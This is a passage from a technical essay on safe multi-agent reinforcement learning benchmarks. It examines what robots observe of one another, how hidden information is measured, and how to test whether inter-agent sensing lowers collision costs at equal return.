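The paper also removes the link between robots and goals, so that either robot earns reward for reaching either goal. Its stated reason is that assigning goals in advance makes the task easier. The change also makes the robots less predictable to one another. A no longer knows that B is going to the blue goal, so both may go for the same goal, and neither can observe that the other is closer. Inter-agent sensing would then help them avoid collisions and stop them wasting time on goals that the other is about to reach.

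### Several agents in one body

Safety-Gymnasium's robot names can be misleading. Multi-Ant consists of separate four-legged robots, while MA-Ant is one four-legged robot whose joints are divided among several agents. One agent may control the front legs and another the back legs, or four agents may control one leg each. Other tasks divide a six-jointed "half-cheetah" among two or six agents, a one-legged "hopper" among three, and a humanoid between two.

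These divided bodies appear in the multi-agent velocity tasks. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost as 1 for every step in which the body moves faster than a threshold. The designers set the threshold at half the top speed that a standard learning algorithm reached after a million steps without a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page, they determined thresholds for eight ways of dividing bodies among agents.

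The speed limit is technically an inter-agent constraint, but it is very different from a rule against collisions because all the agents share one torso. An agent that receives the torso's speed doesn't need to observe the other agents' joints to know whether the team is breaking the limit, but to walk well, it may still need to know what the other legs are doing.

Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the older benchmark behind these tasks, has a setting for how much of the rest of the body each agent observes. It treats the body as a network of connected joints and gives each agent the readings of all joints within a chosen number of links from its own. In the six-agent half-cheetah, each agent controls one joint. At a setting of 0, the agent for the front foot receives only its own joint's readings. At 1 it also receives the shin's readings, at 2 the thigh's as well, and at 5 every joint's. Safety-Gymnasium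 keeps the same interface.

The published results show that agents can meet the speed limits on average using the observations provided. Ji and colleagues tested two algorithms designed for constraints, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, on eight tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. In every task, at least one of the algorithms kept the average cost in testing within the budget. MAPPO-Lagrangian did so in seven tasks. In the eighth, in which two agents jointly control a swimmer, it averaged 59.7, while MACPO averaged 20.8.

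The swimmer result is less impressive than it looks, however, because MACPO's swimmer stayed within the budget without making progress. Its reward was about −4, compared with 40 for an algorithm that ignored the limit. Agents need no observations to keep a body within a speed limit by holding it still.

### Walls, bombs and fingers

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo by adding obstacles to the same divided bodies. In one task, an ant walks along a corridor nine metres wide, and each agent receives a safety penalty of 1 for any step in which the robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over. The safe strip is therefore 5.4 metres wide. In another task, the half-cheetah moves through a corridor that contains moving bombs and is penalised when it comes within nine metres of one.

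Toppling depends on all the legs together, so an agent may benefit from observing its neighbours' joints. The other costs depend on where the body is relative to a wall or a bomb, so the agents need to observe the obstacle more than one another. The walls don't move, so a policy can learn where they are, but a bomb's position changes, so an agent has to observe or infer it.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, a project page covering this benchmark and two related ones, states the broader aim that each robot should satisfy its own safety constraints and consider those of the others, so that the whole team is safe. Most of the tasks on the page test this only among physically connected parts.

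One exception is a task from Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite in which two robot arms must insert a peg into a hole. The agents receive a cost signal if the peg touches or comes too close to certain marked areas while it is out of position. One arm holds the peg and the other holds the part with the hole, so a safe movement for one arm depends on where the other is. Unlike most of the divided-body tasks, this one has a safety rule about the relative position of two separate machines.

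In Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym's hand-over task, two robot hands sit at fixed positions, and one passes an object to the other. The safety cost depends only on how far one finger of the first hand bends. In Safety-Gymnasium's version, the stricter rule covers three joints of the forefinger, and the milder one keeps a single joint within 10 degrees of its middle position, although that joint can move 20 degrees either way. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *shadowhand over safe joint* page, the first hand cannot touch the second or roll the object to it, so it has to throw the object.

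The agent that controls the finger can check this rule from its own joint angles. The receiving hand may still need to observe the throw to make the catch, so hiding the hands from each other could cause them to fail the task without making the finger limit harder to keep. An experimenter who varied what the hands observed and looked only at the costs might conclude that information about the other agent does not matter.

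When a penalty depends on several connected agents, it may be unclear which agent should change its behaviour. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) point out in *SafeDiSTL* that research on constrained multi-agent learning generally assumes a separate cost function for each agent. In their example, three warehouse robots carry a load towards an obstacle. To get past, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive equal blame for a crash, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. Better sensors alone would not solve this, because robots that observed the whole scene would still learn from a misleading penalty.

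### Separate robots that can detect one another

Other test environments with separate robots do combine a rule against collisions with sensors that help the robots avoid them. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) uses simulated agents with a radius of 0.05 units and a sensing radius of 0.5. Each agent receives the relative position and velocity of every other agent within its sensing radius, and collisions between agents count as violations. If the sensing radius is measured from centre to centre, two agents detect each other 0.4 units before they touch. When they meet head-on and brake equally hard, each has 0.2 units in which to react and stop, so a designer can check whether the sensing radius is large enough for the agents' top speed.

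*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses robots that move around a warehouse grid. It defines collisions more strictly than the shield experiments of Yang and Yoshida, in which robots could swap places freely. A robot loses a point if it tries to enter a square that another robot occupies or is trying to enter at the same moment, so swapping places counts as a collision. A robot that waits never loses a point, even if another robot tries to enter its square.

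The robots' observations depend on how they train and act. Under central control, they receive the whole grid, including every robot's position. When they act separately, each receives its own position, its goal and whatever lies within its sensor range. This arrangement is realistic, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the centrally controlled robots collide less often, the reason could be the wider view, the joint choice of actions or both. An experimenter could distinguish these effects by giving the whole grid to robots that act separately.

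The collision penalty is part of the reward, not a separate cost with a budget. Every robot receives an extra point if all of them are at their goals at the same time, so a robot can offset the penalty by helping the team finish.

MatrixWorld, a grid benchmark for pursuit and evasion that Sun, Chang and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats collision handling as a design choice. It covers conflicts between opponents and between teammates, and offers three ways of resolving each type. The choice can affect what agents know as well as the penalties they incur. If a simulator cancels any move into an occupied square, a robot that tries to move but stays in place can infer that something is in the way, even without a sensor for other robots. If the simulator instead removes both colliding robots from the grid, the remaining robots cannot use what those two learned in their next moves.

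Driving simulators usually provide both a collision cost and a way to detect other vehicles. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page describes a cost that the simulator returns separately from the reward. Crashing into another vehicle adds to this cost. Vehicles can detect one another with a simulated laser scanner, whose range and number of beams are adjustable. A scan gives distances but not speeds, so a policy has to estimate speeds from successive scans.

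### Comparing the benchmarks

In the table, the last column assumes that all the agents follow policies that the designer has chosen.

| Benchmark | Rule that involves other agents | What an agent observes of the others | Can users change this? | Can agents keep the rule without observing one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoal, as documented | Avoid collisions, but with no listed cost | The other robot's goal, not its position | Yes, by editing the task | Only by hardly moving |
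| Multi-agent velocity tasks | Speed limit for a shared body | Joints within a chosen number of links | Yes | Yes, by moving slowly |
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | A shared body must not topple or get too close to walls or bombs | Joints within a chosen number of links | Yes | Walls: yes, by staying away. Moving bombs: only if agents can detect or predict the bombs |
| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, hand-over | None; the limit applies to one finger | Irrelevant to the rule | Irrelevant to the rule | Yes, from the finger's own joint angles |
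| *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization* | No collisions between agents | Relative position and velocity within 0.5 units | Yes, by changing the radius | Only by staying put or following a joint plan |
| Warehouse grid | No moves into occupied or contested squares | All robots, or those within sensor range | Yes, it varies with the training scheme | Only by waiting or following a joint plan |
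| MetaDrive | No crashes between vehicles | Laser distances to nearby vehicles | Yes | Only by stopping or following a joint plan |

For a joint plan to work, agents with good policies must also know where the others start, or the designer must separate them in advance, for example by assigning each vehicle its own lane. If starting positions are random and routes cross, agents that have to make progress will generally need sensors or messages to rule out collisions.

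The table also shows why a low cost means different things in different benchmarks. An algorithm that performs well on the velocity tasks has learned to coordinate legs under a speed limit, but this is not evidence that separate robots trained in the same way would avoid one another. To get that evidence, an experimenter needs a benchmark from the last three rows, or a version of MultiGoal with a confirmed collision cost. Tests of the trained policies can then show whether the agents use what they observe.

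### The designers' reasons

The designers explain their safety rules more often than their choices about observation. The Safe Multi-Agent page justifies the limits on finger joints by noting that a policy can work in simulation but seriously damage a real hand if it uses too much force. It also says the multi-agent tasks are meant to make the original tasks more complex, give agents more ways to interact and advance research on safety among robots. These are reasons to add agents, but they don't determine whether the agents should detect one another.

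*Safe Multi Agent Robosuite* says that dividing one robot among several agents makes the benchmark suitable for training modular robots, which consist of many separate parts. It also describes the tasks as partially observable. Limited observation is plausible for a modular robot, since a module may have sensors for its own joint but only a slow connection to distant ones. Multi-Agent MuJoCo's setting can represent this directly, with fewer links for modules with poorer connections.

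No similar argument obviously applies to MultiGoal. Its robots can detect goals, hazards and vases up to three metres away in every direction, so a designer who wanted to model realistic hardware would have to explain why the same equipment can't detect another robot. The designer might have a good reason, such as testing whether robots can coordinate through conventions or messages, but would then need to document that purpose and add a collision cost to the task so that the experiment measured whether the robots had succeeded.

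## Testing whether hidden information matters in a benchmark

A benchmark can hide a lot from its agents without changing what they can achieve. Robot A in the hospital corridor may not be able to see the colour of B's parcel, but the colour would not affect how A drives. A may also not be able to see B at the far end, but it does not need to if both robots follow a timetable. To find out whether hidden information matters, an experimenter has to compare what agents achieve with and without it.

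### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, for years one of the most popular benchmarks for cooperative agents, consists of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view, and the game's own program controls the enemy. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received no information about the battle except their own identity number and how many steps had passed. On several maps, these agents won about as often as agents with normal observations. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

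The battles always began the same way and unfolded with little randomness, so agents could win by memorising a sequence of actions. If the starting state and all transitions are fixed, at least one optimal joint policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so the best achievable result is the same however little the agents observe.

To fix this, Ellis and colleagues randomised the teams and starting positions in a new version, SMACv2. Agents without observations could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. This shows that agents need to observe something, but not that they lack anything their teammates know. Ellis and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of *meaningful* partial observability, in which one agent must observe something that is relevant to another agent's choice and that the other agent can neither observe nor infer.

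This definition suits a test of teamwork but is too narrow for safety. It excludes facts that no agent observes, such as a wet patch outside both robots' sensor range. A designer deciding whether to add a sensor needs to consider those facts too.

Ellis and colleagues also built a mode that varies what teammates know. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. For each other agent, a single random draw decides whether it will ever see that enemy, and p is the probability that it will. With p = 1, teams of six came close to mastering some of the battles against five enemies. With p = 0, they struggled to get even modest results, and they did hardly better with p = 0.5. The battles were otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the missing information.

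This result depended on removing the list of currently available attacks that the game normally gives each agent. The list reveals which enemies are in range, and when the agents kept it, the value of p made little difference. Hiding one input may therefore have no effect if another input serves the same purpose.

### Measuring what trained agents use

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 scenarios from several popular benchmarks. They trained agents with IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic, and MAPPO, which uses a central critic. For each algorithm, they compared policies with memory to policies that respond only to the current observation, and they repeated every training run with ten random seeds.

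Their first measure is the *memory gap*:

Δ = J(policy with memory) − J(policy without memory)

where J is the average return, the total reward per run. They paired runs with the same seed and algorithm and tested whether the typical difference was above zero. They also required evidence that the agents' histories helped to predict their actions, so that a gap could not count if the agents made no use of their memory.

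The other measures use *conditional mutual information*. I(X; Y | Z) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. It is zero if X adds nothing. Let h be an agent's history up to the previous step, o its current observation and a the action it now chooses. *Private information flow* from A to B is

PIF = I(h_A, o_A ; a_B | h_B, o_B)

Suppose an analyst knows everything B has observed and done and wants to predict B's next action. The formula measures how much A's records would improve the prediction.

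*Directed action information* leaves out both current observations and averages over the T steps of a run:

DAI = (1/T) · Σ I(h_A ; a_B | h_B)

This measure is positive if, for example, A turns into the bay and B sees that the corridor is clear and drives on. A's past then helps to predict B's action, because B's own past does not yet include the observation B is responding to. Tessera and colleagues divide both measures by the uncertainty about B's action that remains once the analyst knows B's own data, which gives a share between 0 and 1.

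Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when the variables are unrelated. As a baseline, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each run and calculated the measures again. They counted a measure as present in a scenario if its real value exceeded the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one training setup. The table shows how many scenarios passed. Its third row covers *synchronous coordination*, in which one agent's action helps to predict another's at the same step, even when both agents' current observations are known.

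| | Particle worlds | StarCraft-style, original | StarCraft-style, randomised | Divided robot bodies | Hanabi | Overcooked, original | Overcooked, redesigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory raises return | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 | 16 of 37 |
| Private information flow | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 26 of 37 |
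| Synchronous coordination | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 24 of 37 |
| Directed action information | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 30 of 37 |

The agents' histories helped predict their actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16. Agents therefore often remember things that do not help them. Finding that a policy responds to an input does not show that the agent needs it.

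Two-thirds of the randomised StarCraft-style maps passed the test for private information flow, the same share as the original maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have achieved its aim. But they tested only three randomised maps, and they do not report testing the mode that hides enemies from teammates, which Ellis and colleagues added for this purpose.

### Overcooked before and after its redesign

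In Overcooked, cooks in a small grid kitchen prepare and deliver soup together. In the original benchmark, every agent sees the whole kitchen. Researchers have often used it to test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners, and agents trained separately often fail when paired.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that most of these failures occurred mainly because agents lacked experience of the situations that an unfamiliar partner's habits created, and had little to do with coordination. They trained agents from a wider range of starting situations, without ever pairing them with unfamiliar partners. In one layout, this reduced the difference between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners from 61 points to 8.

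Gessler and colleagues then redesigned the benchmark so that agents would need information from each other. They limited each agent's view to a set radius but noted that this was not enough, so they also added several recipes and a sign that shows the current one only to nearby agents. A cook who can't see the sign has to learn the recipe from its partner, who can signal through its movements or by placing ingredients on a counter. Some layouts also have a button that displays the recipe, with a small penalty for using it. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the button's advantage is that agents don't need to agree on its meaning beforehand.

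In the redesigned kitchens, training in varied situations was no longer enough for agents to work well with new partners. In one of the layouts with a button, agents trained this way scored 156 with their usual partners and −17 with unfamiliar ones. Each pair had developed its own signals, which other agents couldn't interpret.

By their criterion, Tessera and colleagues found private information flow in 20 per cent of the original layouts and 82 per cent of the redesigned ones. They take this to confirm that their measure detects what the designers intended to add. The comparison is not quite even, because each redesigned layout had four training setups in which to pass and each original had only two. The full view made a central critic redundant in the original kitchens, so they used only IPPO there. Six of the eleven redesigned layouts were also new kitchens, so the recipes and the limited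 view were not the only changes.

### Why private information flow is hard to interpret

A more basic problem is that the true value of private information flow is zero in any benchmark where agents act separately, however much B would benefit from what A knows. B draws its action from a distribution that depends only on B's own history and current observation, so A's records would not help an analyst who already knew that history and observation to predict the action. The exception is when B's policy has another input that the formula leaves out.

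Estimates can still be positive because an estimator with limited data cannot fully account for B's long history, and A's records may fill in some of what it missed. Shuffling the actions does not solve this, because it breaks the link between B's actions and B's own observations as well as the link between the agents. The rise from 20 to 82 per cent is evidence that the redesign changed how the agents' behaviour was related, but it does not measure how much the hidden recipe mattered.

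Directed action information avoids this problem by leaving out B's current observation, but it does not show that A influenced B. If A sees the floor-cleaning robot one step before B does and both brake, A's history helps predict B's braking, even though B would have braked without A.

### Three particle worlds

Tessera and colleagues also used MAPPO to train agents in each of three simple tasks where the agents move around a plane as dots.

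In *Simple Reference*, two agents each have a target landmark, but each observes the other's target instead of its own. They can send each other messages of ten numbers at every step, so an agent can receive its target repeatedly and has little need to remember it. After accounting for the agents' current observations, their histories explained only about 6 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about their actions, the lowest share of the three tasks. Directed action information was also low.

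In *Speaker-Listener*, the speaker sees the target but can't move, and the listener can move but doesn't see the target. The speaker can send only three numbers at a time. This task had the highest directed action information, at over 15 per cent, because the listener depends on the speaker throughout.

In *Simple Spread*, agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages, so they can learn which landmark a teammate is heading for only by watching it move. Of the three tasks, agents used their histories most in this one, and directed action information was about 12 per cent. This task is also the most like avoiding a collision with a silent robot.

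Tessera and colleagues conclude that information bottlenecks shape how agents coordinate. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in their goals and in whether every agent can move. A stronger test would keep one task fixed and change only what the agents receive, for example by narrowing the message channel in Simple Reference from ten numbers to three.

In one such change, they added random noise to the observations of agents without memory. Returns fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference. The agents' actions had also followed their observations more closely in Simple Spread, so the statistical measure agreed with the result of the intervention in this case.

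### What these measures leave out

All of the measures describe the policies that particular algorithms learned. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own, so hidden information is central to the game. Yet memory brought no significant gain, and Tessera and colleagues found no private information flow. They explain that the two algorithms failed to make good use of memory in this game. A better algorithm could give a different result in the same game.

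The memory gap can also be misleading because policies with memory are harder to train. In one of the original Overcooked kitchens, where agents see everything, policies with memory scored 220 points lower than those without. An agent can ignore its memory, so this loss must come from training. In other scenarios, the same difficulty could hide a real benefit of memory.

The study's main limitation for safety is that it measures return but not a separate safety cost. A safety test has to measure both crashes and deliveries, because information about another robot might prevent crashes without increasing deliveries, or the reverse.

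### A test for safety

To test whether agents need information about one another to stay safe, an experimenter can train three versions of the same team:

- **Present:** each agent receives the other agents' true positions and velocities.
- **Absent:** zeros replace those numbers, so the network keeps the same size.
- **Shuffled:** each agent receives the positions and velocities that the other agents had in a different run.

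The learning algorithm, network, training time and random seeds should be the same for all three. The shuffled version shows whether a difference between the other two comes from the information itself or from having extra numbers that change over time. The shuffled data should come from whole runs, so that the movements look realistic. Starting positions should be random, because if every run unfolds the same way, another run's data will be almost as good as the real data.

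The experimenter should train a separate team on the shuffled data, not just shuffle the inputs of a finished policy. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that unrestricted shuffling causes errors because it forces a model to extrapolate. For example, a robot might detect a bump from B while its input places B ten metres away. If the robot then behaves badly, the reason could be that it has never encountered such a contradiction, not that it needs B's position. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) also argues that measuring a variable's importance requires training at least one more model.

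### Comparing costs at equal return

A low safety cost may only show that agents have stopped doing their task, as with SigmaRL's nearly stationary driving policy. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a team of drones trained without demonstrations collided less than most other versions but flew so cautiously that it seldom completed its task.

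In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), algorithms that stayed within the cost budget on Safety-Gymnasium tasks had very different returns. When two agents shared control of a four-legged robot with a speed limit, one algorithm had an average cost of 0.5 and a return of 378, while another had a cost of 13.8 and a return of 1,330. Both were within the budget of 25. In the easiest MultiGoal task, which has no hazards, all five algorithms had a cost of zero, but their returns ranged from 0.14 to 10.

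The experimenter should therefore compare the versions at the same return. Let C(r) be the lowest average cost at which a version of the team earns a return of at least r. The value of the information for safety at that return is

V(r) = C_absent(r) − C_present(r)

The crossing with the floor-cleaning robot shows why the choice of r, the number of safe crossings per round, matters. A robot with no sensor has 0.05 collisions for every 0.20 safe crossings, or r/4 collisions per round. A robot with a perfect sensor has no collisions up to r = 0.80. The sensor therefore prevents 0.10 collisions per round at r = 0.40 and 0.20 at r = 0.80. It prevents none at r = 0, where neither robot has to move, so an experimenter who let both robots stand still would conclude that the sensor was useless.

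Trained teams will not all reach the same return, so the experimenter can train each version with several cost budgets, plot return against cost, and read off the costs at returns chosen in advance. The return should count only progress on the task, because including a penalty for collisions would mix task progress with cost, which the comparison is meant to separate.

### Interpreting the results

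| Cost at the same return | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Lower with real data than with either alternative | Agents use the data to avoid harm | Which data they need, and from how far away |
| About the same in all three versions | Agents do not need the data, already have it in another form, or have not learned to use it | Other inputs, the size of the penalty, and a hand-written policy that uses the data |
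| Lower with no data than with shuffled data | Irrelevant inputs hinder learning | Longer training or a simpler input |
| Higher with real data than with no data | The data leads agents to take more risks or makes learning harder | Recorded near misses, and more training runs |
| Without real data, agents never reach the chosen return | The task itself depends on the data | The comparison at a lower return |

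The hardest result to interpret is one in which agents are equally safe with and without the hidden information. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of obstacle avoidance, found that agents with full observation and an ordinary reward still collided in 13.5 per cent of runs. Agents with the same observations but a reward designed to keep them away from obstacles had no collisions. The paper suggests that the ordinary penalty, 0.2 per step, was too small to make a detour worthwhile, although it did not test this. Robots may likewise ignore one another's positions because the penalty for colliding is too small. Repeating the test with a larger penalty or a stricter limit on collisions would help to rule this out.

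A hand-written policy can also test whether the hidden information matters. If it uses the other agents' positions to match the trained agents' return at a lower cost, the information is useful and the trained agents have failed to exploit it.

The cost may also stay the same because agents use extra information to earn higher returns within the same budget. Patel and Truong let agents post their position, intentions and willingness to yield on a shared board when they predicted danger. Without the board, the best return within the budget fell from 2,054 to 1,907 for a half-cheetah divided between two agents, and from 1,468 to 1,365 for a four-legged robot divided among four. Costs stayed within the budget in both tasks, so checking only whether the agents met the limit would have missed the board's benefit.

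In a MultiGoal task with hazards, removing the board raised both return and cost. The agents may have become more reckless or just moved more. Comparing costs at the same return would help distinguish these explanations.

Comparisons of full and partial observation should also use the same type of network for both. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested three simulated robots crossing a space with four obstacles. Robots that observed everything collided in 7 to 8 per cent of runs, while robots that sensed only their surroundings never collided. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two kinds of robot used different types of network. The robots with local sensing also reached only 93 to 95 per cent of their goals, compared with about 99 per cent for the others, because they sometimes waited instead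 of going through narrow gaps. All the collisions were with obstacles, so the result is little evidence of whether robots need to observe one another.

### Checking what the agents still know

The "absent" version is a fair test only if the agents can't get the information another way. MultiGoal's goal sensors, for example, give clues about where the other robot is heading. To check for such clues, the experimenter can train a separate network to predict B's position from A's history. If its predictions are much better than a guess based on where B usually is, A still has some of the information. The experimenter can then remove the clues or report that the test covers only the direct sensor.

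The result also depends on which agents lose the information. If A can't observe B but B can still observe A, B may learn to keep out of the way, and the cost may not change. Hiding the agents from each other removes this protection. Testing both arrangements can show whether every robot needs the sensor or one is enough.

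## Whether more information makes cooperating agents safer

Experiments like these measure the value of information one benchmark at a time. There is also a general argument for letting the agents in any cooperative benchmark observe one another:

1. A team can ignore any extra information it receives.
2. Extra information therefore cannot raise the lowest cost that the team can achieve.
3. A cooperative benchmark should therefore let its agents observe one another.

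The second step holds for a team with the best possible joint policy. The third step goes beyond that case, because the agents in a benchmark have to learn their policies and people use the results to judge how robots will behave elsewhere.

### Why an ideal team cannot lose

Suppose the hospital's two robots have three-metre sensors, and the designer adds a radio link that gives each robot the other's position. The robots can ignore the radio, so every joint policy that was possible before is still possible. Having more policies to choose from cannot raise the lowest achievable cost. This also holds when the choice is limited to policies that earn at least a given return r, so V(r), the amount by which the information reduces the cost, is never negative for ideal teams.

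*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a small game in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff and must decide whether the AI should carry out a certain action. Each has its own observation. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off. The paper proves that giving either player a more informative observation, or more messages to choose from, never lowers the best average payoff the two can achieve.

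"More informative" here describes each player's observations separately, not the team's combined knowledge. In one example, the person and the AI each observe one of two coin tosses. Acting pays 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match, and not acting pays nothing. The best possible average is 0.75. If the person instead observes only whether the coins differ, and the AI observes nothing, the best average rises to 1, even though the team has less information in total. Similarly, replacing each robot's own position with the distance between the robots does not add information in this sense, so the team's best achievable performance could improve or worsen.

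The players must also choose their policies jointly. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the person considers only their own observation, the AI adapts, and better information for the person lowers the pair's average payoff. The action's payoff is 1 in case 1, −4 in case 3, and either 2 or −3 in case 2, depending on a fact that only the AI observes. A person who can tell all three cases apart stops the action in case 2, because its average payoff there is −0.5, and the pair average 0.33. A person who can't tell case 1 from case 2 allows the action in both. The AI then switches itself off whenever the payoff in case 2 would be −3, and the pair's average rises to 0.5. Robots that learn separately could have the same problem, since better information for one robot may change its behaviour in a way that hurts the pair. Agents with opposing interests don't choose jointly either, and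 information can harm them more directly.

Finally, sending the information must carry no penalty. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) subtract a communication cost from the team's reward at every step. If there is no penalty for sending nothing, a team that chooses what to send can always do as well as it could without communicating, but compulsory messages could leave it worse off.

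### What learned policies do with extra inputs

A trained team may fall well short of the best possible one. With extra inputs, its networks must learn more from the same amount of experience, so the team may end up with a worse policy than it would have found without them. In the SigmaRL experiments, even rearranging the same facts changed how often the cars collided.

The message board that Patel and Truong tested provides some evidence about extra information. Their method, Co2PO, repeats four operations at every time step:

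1. Each agent uses its own observation to estimate the probability that its cost will exceed 0.1 at some point in the next few steps (eight in the main settings).
2. If this probability is above a threshold, the agent posts a message. It contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned description of its intentions, its willingness to yield and the estimated probability.
3. Each agent reads up to three current messages, choosing the senders whose state summaries are most similar to its own.
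4. Each agent chooses an action based on its own observation and these messages.

The threshold adjusts so that agents post about 5 per cent of the time, and training includes a small penalty for posting. The risk predictor learns by comparing its estimates with the costs that follow.

The table covers two of the speed-limit tasks, each with a cost budget of 25. It lists each method's best return within the budget and its cost at the end of training.

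| Version | Half-cheetah, two agents: return | Final cost | Four-legged robot, four agents: return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages when predicted risk is high | 2,054 | 15.2 | 1,468 | 11.3 |
| Messages at every step | 1,915 | Comparable | 1,284 | Comparable |
| No messages | 1,907 | Below 25 | 1,365 | Below 25 |
| Messages, but no training for the risk predictor | 1,936 | 23.1 | 566 | 28.2 |
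| MAPPO-Lagrangian, which has no messages | 1,904 | 1.1 | 1,374 | 1.5 |

Selective messages raised returns in both tasks. Without them, Co2PO did about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian. But on the four-legged robot, agents that posted constantly got lower returns than agents that never posted, even though they could in principle have ignored the board. When Patel and Truong stopped training the risk predictor, the return on this robot fell by more than half and the cost exceeded the budget. Messages that have little to do with danger can evidently be worse than none, although the network that predicts risk also writes the messages, so their content may have suffered too.

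Co2PO improved return but not safety. Across four speed-limit tasks, its best return within the budget was about 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its final cost averaged 12.3, compared with 1.5 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Depending on the task, between 29 and 45 per cent of Co2PO's evaluation runs exceeded the budget, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Most of these violations probably occurred early in training, since the final averages were within the budget. Some of the extra return may have come from using more of the budget, because a robot that breaks the speed limit more often covers more ground.

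Earlier warnings worked better. When the predictor flagged danger only at the present step, the final cost averaged 19.3. When it predicted danger eight steps ahead, the cost fell to 9.4 and the return rose slightly. Intermediate settings gave costs between these two, but the cost did not fall steadily as the predictor's range increased, and each result comes from only three training runs.

In the two MultiGoal tasks with hazards, no method met the budget. In the easier one, Co2PO finished with a cost of 79 and a return of 2.6. HAPPO, which uses no messages and ignores costs, did better on both measures, with a cost of 47 and a return of 8.8. The constrained methods had evidently not learned the task well, so these results are weak evidence about the value of messages.

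Information also can't help much if the reward gives an agent little reason to use it. The obstacle-avoidance study described earlier, *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target beyond two pillars. Under the ordinary reward, letting the arm observe the pillars did not significantly lower its collision rate. Adding a penalty that starts 8 centimetres from a pillar and grows as the arm gets closer did significantly lower it. With this penalty, even arms that could not observe the pillars stayed at least 48 millimetres away on average, compared with 10 millimetres under the ordinary reward.

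The new penalty helped most when Hao enlarged the hidden pillars from a radius of 3 centimetres to 5.5 without retraining the arms. Arms trained with the penalty collided in fewer than 6 per cent of runs, while arms trained without it collided in 90 per cent. Making the ordinary collision penalty 50 times larger was much less effective. It reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent, but arms trained this way reached the target safely in only 18 per cent of runs with the largest pillars.

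These arms could manage without observing the pillars because each pillar stayed within 15 millimetres of the same place in every run, so the arms could learn which areas to avoid. They could not learn to avoid another robot this way, because it has no usual place. A wider margin can make up for small errors in the robot's estimated position, but not for the lack of any estimate.

Observing more does not necessarily make a trained team safer, but this does not contradict the second step of the argument, which is about the best policies, not learned ones. To guard against a worse result, an experimenter can take a team trained without the extra input, add the input with its connection weights set to zero, and continue training. The team initially behaves exactly as before, and if it gets worse, the experimenter can go back to the original. In a benchmark that ranks learning algorithms, an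 algorithm's failure to use available information is a useful result.

### When sharing makes good policies easier to find

Sharing can also make good policies easier to compute. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) study agents that share some of their observations and actions, possibly after a delay. Finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone, is PSPACE-hard if the agents share nothing, even when their observations are informative. It is also PSPACE-hard if they share information but their observations may be uninformative.

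When both conditions hold, their algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time for several common forms of sharing, such as passing on all information one step late. Observations count as informative if different beliefs about the state always lead to sufficiently different predictions of what the agents will observe. A noisy sensor that reports the true state a fixed fraction of the time meets this condition. Quasi-polynomial time is slow but much faster than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, it typically means about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, for exponential time. The algorithms save time by keeping only a compressed version of the shared history, such as its most recent part.

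An equilibrium is not always the team's best plan. If both robots keep to the left of a wide corridor although the right side is faster, neither can switch sides alone without risking a collision. Liu and Zhang need further assumptions to find the best joint policy.

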